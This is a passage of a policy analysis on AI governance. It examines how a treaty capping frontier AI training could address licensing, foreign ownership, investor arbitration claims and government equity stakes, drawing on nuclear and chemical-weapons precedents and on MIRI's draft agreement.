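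Urenco's worst failure was letting its centrifuge designs be copied. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gained access to them while working for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s. In 1975, four years after the treaty took effect, he left for Pakistan and used what he had learned to build its enrichment programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build and run thousands of centrifuges. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

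### Reactors and defence contractors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which applies the Atomic Energy Act's ban on foreign-controlled reactor licensees, has never fixed a percentage for foreign ownership. In 1999 it let AmerGen, half owned by British Energy, take over a reactor at Three Mile Island on conditions that kept Americans in charge of safety. But in 2012 a licensing board ruled that UniStar, which belonged entirely to the French utility EDF, was ineligible for a license to build a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The NRC let the ruling stand the next year. Foreign ownership may not have been the reason the project failed, because cheap gas had already weakened the case for the reactor.

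Section 184 of the same act would be more useful for AI. It forbids anyone to transfer a reactor licence, directly or by selling control of the company that holds it, unless the NRC consents in writing. A new owner takes over the old owner's duties, so a sale does not end them.

Defence contractors follow a different model. BAE Systems, a British company, does a great deal of classified American work through an American subsidiary that operates under a special security agreement. The parent may appoint some directors, but government-approved American outside directors must outnumber them. A committee of cleared directors and officers oversees classified information and exports. The parent collects the profits without seeing the classified work. The company accepts these terms because it wants the contracts, and the Pentagon can stop buying if it breaks them.

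Special boards would do little for restraint. They protect information from a foreign owner, and an American director has no more reason than a Japanese one to want smaller training runs. They could help if a Gulf fund bought control of a developer, because outside directors could stop the fund from quietly sending weights or engineers abroad.

### What the draft AI agreements contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public draft of an AI agreement. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴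 operations, a limit that many existing models exceeded, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft works through states. Each party promises not to permit forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", a phrase the draft does not define. Companies would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility, though they would still own the chips. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing.

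None of the fifteen articles mentions shareholders, but two of them would affect investors:

- **Chips.** Article I lets only parties "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. If the Emirates stayed out, that would presumably catch the machines that G42's cloud division runs in New York. MGX's shares in a company that owns chips are a harder case. Under the reasoning in *Barcelona Traction*, the company owns the chips and its shareholders do not.
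- **Money.** Article VIII forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding it. If Singapore joined, GIC could not finance a laboratory that did such research. It is less clear whether GIC could buy that laboratory's shares on the stock exchange, since the money would go to the seller.

An earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations and requires each state to regulate developers under its jurisdiction. It would ban possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Read literally, that would take existing products off the market. Shareholders would therefore lose far more than under MIRI's draft, which leaves today's models in service, and would have stronger claims to compensation.

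Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcing AI rules by controlling access to chips. Governments would let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they complied with domestic rules, and would let states import the chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic rules. He thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He notes that goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making an AI chip are done by only one to three companies.

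The number of sites would still be a problem:

| Regime | Sites | Checks | What inspectors look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Roughly 5,000 private plants | About 200 industry inspections a year | Quantities of listed chemicals |
| Urenco | Four enrichment plants | Regular visits by nuclear inspectors | Uranium and its level of enrichment |
| American power reactors | Fewer than 60 | Two resident inspectors at each | Safety and fuel |
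| MIRI's draft | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Continuous monitoring | Chips and training runs |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A missed cluster of 16 would matter little by itself, because it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

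AI inspectors would also see more valuable secrets than chemical inspectors do. Under MIRI's draft, a developer would show the international body all the code and data for a medium-sized training run and hand over copies of the model on request. An inspector could memorise a useful training method and take it home, and a developer would dislike that risk whoever its shareholders were.

### Obligations tied to place and computing capacity

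This provision is the most worth copying because it makes ownership nearly irrelevant. A good clause would oblige each state to stop forbidden training by anyone on its territory. It would also cover any company organised or managed there, whoever owns it, and the companies it controls abroad. That would close the gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention and apply to an American developer's subsidiary in the Gulf.

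Inspection would be cheap by the industry's standards. If the United States had 1,000 monitored sites with two resident inspectors at each, and an inspector cost $250,000 a year, the bill would be:

1,000 × 2 × $250,000 = $500 million a year

Anthropic took in about that much revenue every three days in the third quarter. The main cost is the value of the models companies could not train.

The main objection is that a computing threshold soon becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match the ability that once required 243 times as many (3⁵). To address this, MIRI's draft would let a technical body lower the threshold at short notice and would restrict research into better training methods. In the United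 States, a ban on research would raise free speech questions that courts have never settled, even for nuclear secrets.

### Licences that survive a change of owner

Congress could require a licence to train large models and, as in section 184, require the regulator's approval for any transfer of the licence or of control over its holder. Training limits would stay in force after a merger, a bankruptcy sale or a takeover by a foreign fund. The rule should also cover the sale of weights and training code without the company. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but no notice when someone buys the company that owns them. The chip register proposed in the draft lists each chip's location, type and serial number, but not its owner.

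Developers would face delays, since the NRC can take months to approve a transfer, and a company that needed a rescuer might not have that long. The strongest objection is that officials could abuse the power this would give them. A president could hold up a merger to punish a company that had criticised him, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests this is a realistic worry. Published criteria, a deadline and court review would reduce the risk. A licence would also favour companies that already had one, because a newcomer would have to persuade the regulator before it could compete.

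A developer's licence could not bind its best researchers if they resigned and joined a laboratory in a country outside the agreement.

### Disclosing owners

The home state could require a developer to name everyone who owns at least 1% of its value, including holders of non-voting shares, and to trace funds and shell companies to the people or governments behind them. The current threshold is 5% of a class of voting shares.

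Companies already collect most of this information for tax and sanctions checks, so the cost would be small. Political opposition may be a larger obstacle. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. Investors who value privacy would object again.

The more serious criticism is that disclosure would restrain nobody. It would help the home state see conflicts of interest, such as a foreign official who negotiates over a training cap while overseeing shares in the companies it would affect. It would also show which governments to approach before signing. But other parties to the agreement would learn little from it about whether the United States was keeping its promise, so the disclosure requirement belongs in domestic law. Putting it in the treaty could give China grounds to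 complain about who owns shares in Californian companies.

### Capping foreign stakes

A cap on foreign ownership is the crudest option. If no foreign investor could own more than 10% of a developer, SoftBank would have to sell about 3% of OpenAI, worth roughly $26 billion at the March valuation. OpenAI could no longer raise money from its largest foreign backer, and other investors would wonder whether the cap might later be lowered.

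Capping foreign ownership would gain the United States very little, because foreign shareholders already have so little say over training. Americans who bought the shares instead would lose just as much from a halt in training and could lobby against it more freely. A cap would also let Singaporean and South Korean investors claim discrimination, which they could not do under a general limit on training.

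A rule against foreign *control* would be easier to defend. It could resemble the reactor law, with exceptions for allies and special boards for borderline cases. It would not affect today's passive stakes and would mainly stop a foreign state from taking over a developer to relocate it.

### Excluding arbitration claims

States that sign an AI agreement could add a clause barring investors from seeking compensation before an international tribunal for measures the agreement requires. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, is a good model. Australia's dispute with Philip Morris led the negotiators to let any member exclude tobacco control measures from investor arbitration. Japan and Singapore belong to the successor agreement, which kept the rule, so both have accepted this kind of exclusion for tobacco.

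The home state would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the clause, because shareholders such as GIC would probably lose their claims anyway. The clause would matter more to France or Britain, which have older treaties with broader protections.

The best argument against the exclusion is that a government could close a company for political reasons, call the closure an AI safety measure, and leave its foreign shareholders with no tribunal. The exclusion should therefore cover only general limits that match the agreement, not orders against a single company. Domestic courts, where the large claims would be brought, should stay open to everyone.

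The clause would bind Singapore's investors only if Singapore agreed to it, either by joining or in an exchange of letters with Washington.

### Bringing in the investor states

If Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states joined, each would have to stop forbidden training on its own territory. Under a clause like MIRI's Article VIII, they would also have to keep their funds from financing it elsewhere. That would do more than any rule about shares to close the route through Abu Dhabi.

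The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to join by denying outsiders something valuable, and Belfield and MIRI's team propose doing the same for AI with chips. MIRI's draft would set a presumption against selling AI chips to any state outside the agreement. That threat would matter to the Emirates, which depend on American chips, but it would matter less if China stayed outside and sold its own.

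Each extra member can delay or weaken an agreement, which is the usual objection to a large membership. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 could take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it. Several never did, so it is still not in force. An AI agreement should start once the main home states have ratified and let investor states join later. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China makes the decisions, so Abu Dhabi could join without gaining a veto. It might not accept those terms, since investor states would want something in return for joining.

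Taiwan needs separate treatment because China would not accept it as a party, yet Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and owns a small stake in Anthropic. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

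### Government equity

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his officials were considering public stakes in the leading AI companies, saying that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Officials had discussed a plan with Sam Altman in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government and a fund would pass some of the returns to households. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of the stakes in Trump's plan was undecided, and Deutscher reports no voting rights or board seats in any of the proposals.

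Shares alone would give the government little control. Suppose that Anthropic issued enough new Class A shares to make the government owner of half the company. It would have to issue 13.4 billion, as many as all its existing shares, and Class A would grow from 7.7 billion to 21.1 billion. The government's share of the general vote would be:

13.4 ÷ 21.1 × 49.9% = 31.7%

The founders would keep their majority, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its four directors, and the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's board. A government that wanted to direct research would have to change those structures by law or negotiation. The US government has not always wanted that kind of control. When it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

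A donation of shares would cost the Treasury nothing but would dilute the other shareholders. A compulsory 50% stake would move about $650 billion of Anthropic's value to the government at the first day's closing price. If foreigners own around a tenth of the company, they would lose about $65 billion of that. A forced transfer looks much more like a taking of property than a training cap does, so GIC would have a stronger claim against the stake than against a halt.

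The more serious objection is that a government that owns shares profits from the activity it has promised to limit. If it owned half of Anthropic and a halt then cut the company's value in half, the public fund would lose $325 billion, or about $2,400 for each of roughly 135 million American households. Voters who expected a yearly dividend would notice, and a president would find the halt harder to sustain. China already has this problem because some of its cities invested in Zhipu.

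Two governments own most of Urenco and still keep it within strict limits, which supporters can cite as a precedent. But those limits let Urenco sell as much reactor fuel as its customers want, while a training cap would stop developers from making their next product.

A golden share like the one in US Steel would avoid the conflict of interest, because it carries no claim on profits. A licensing law would still be better, since it would cover every developer at once and could require the agency to refuse a forbidden training run instead of leaving the choice to the president.
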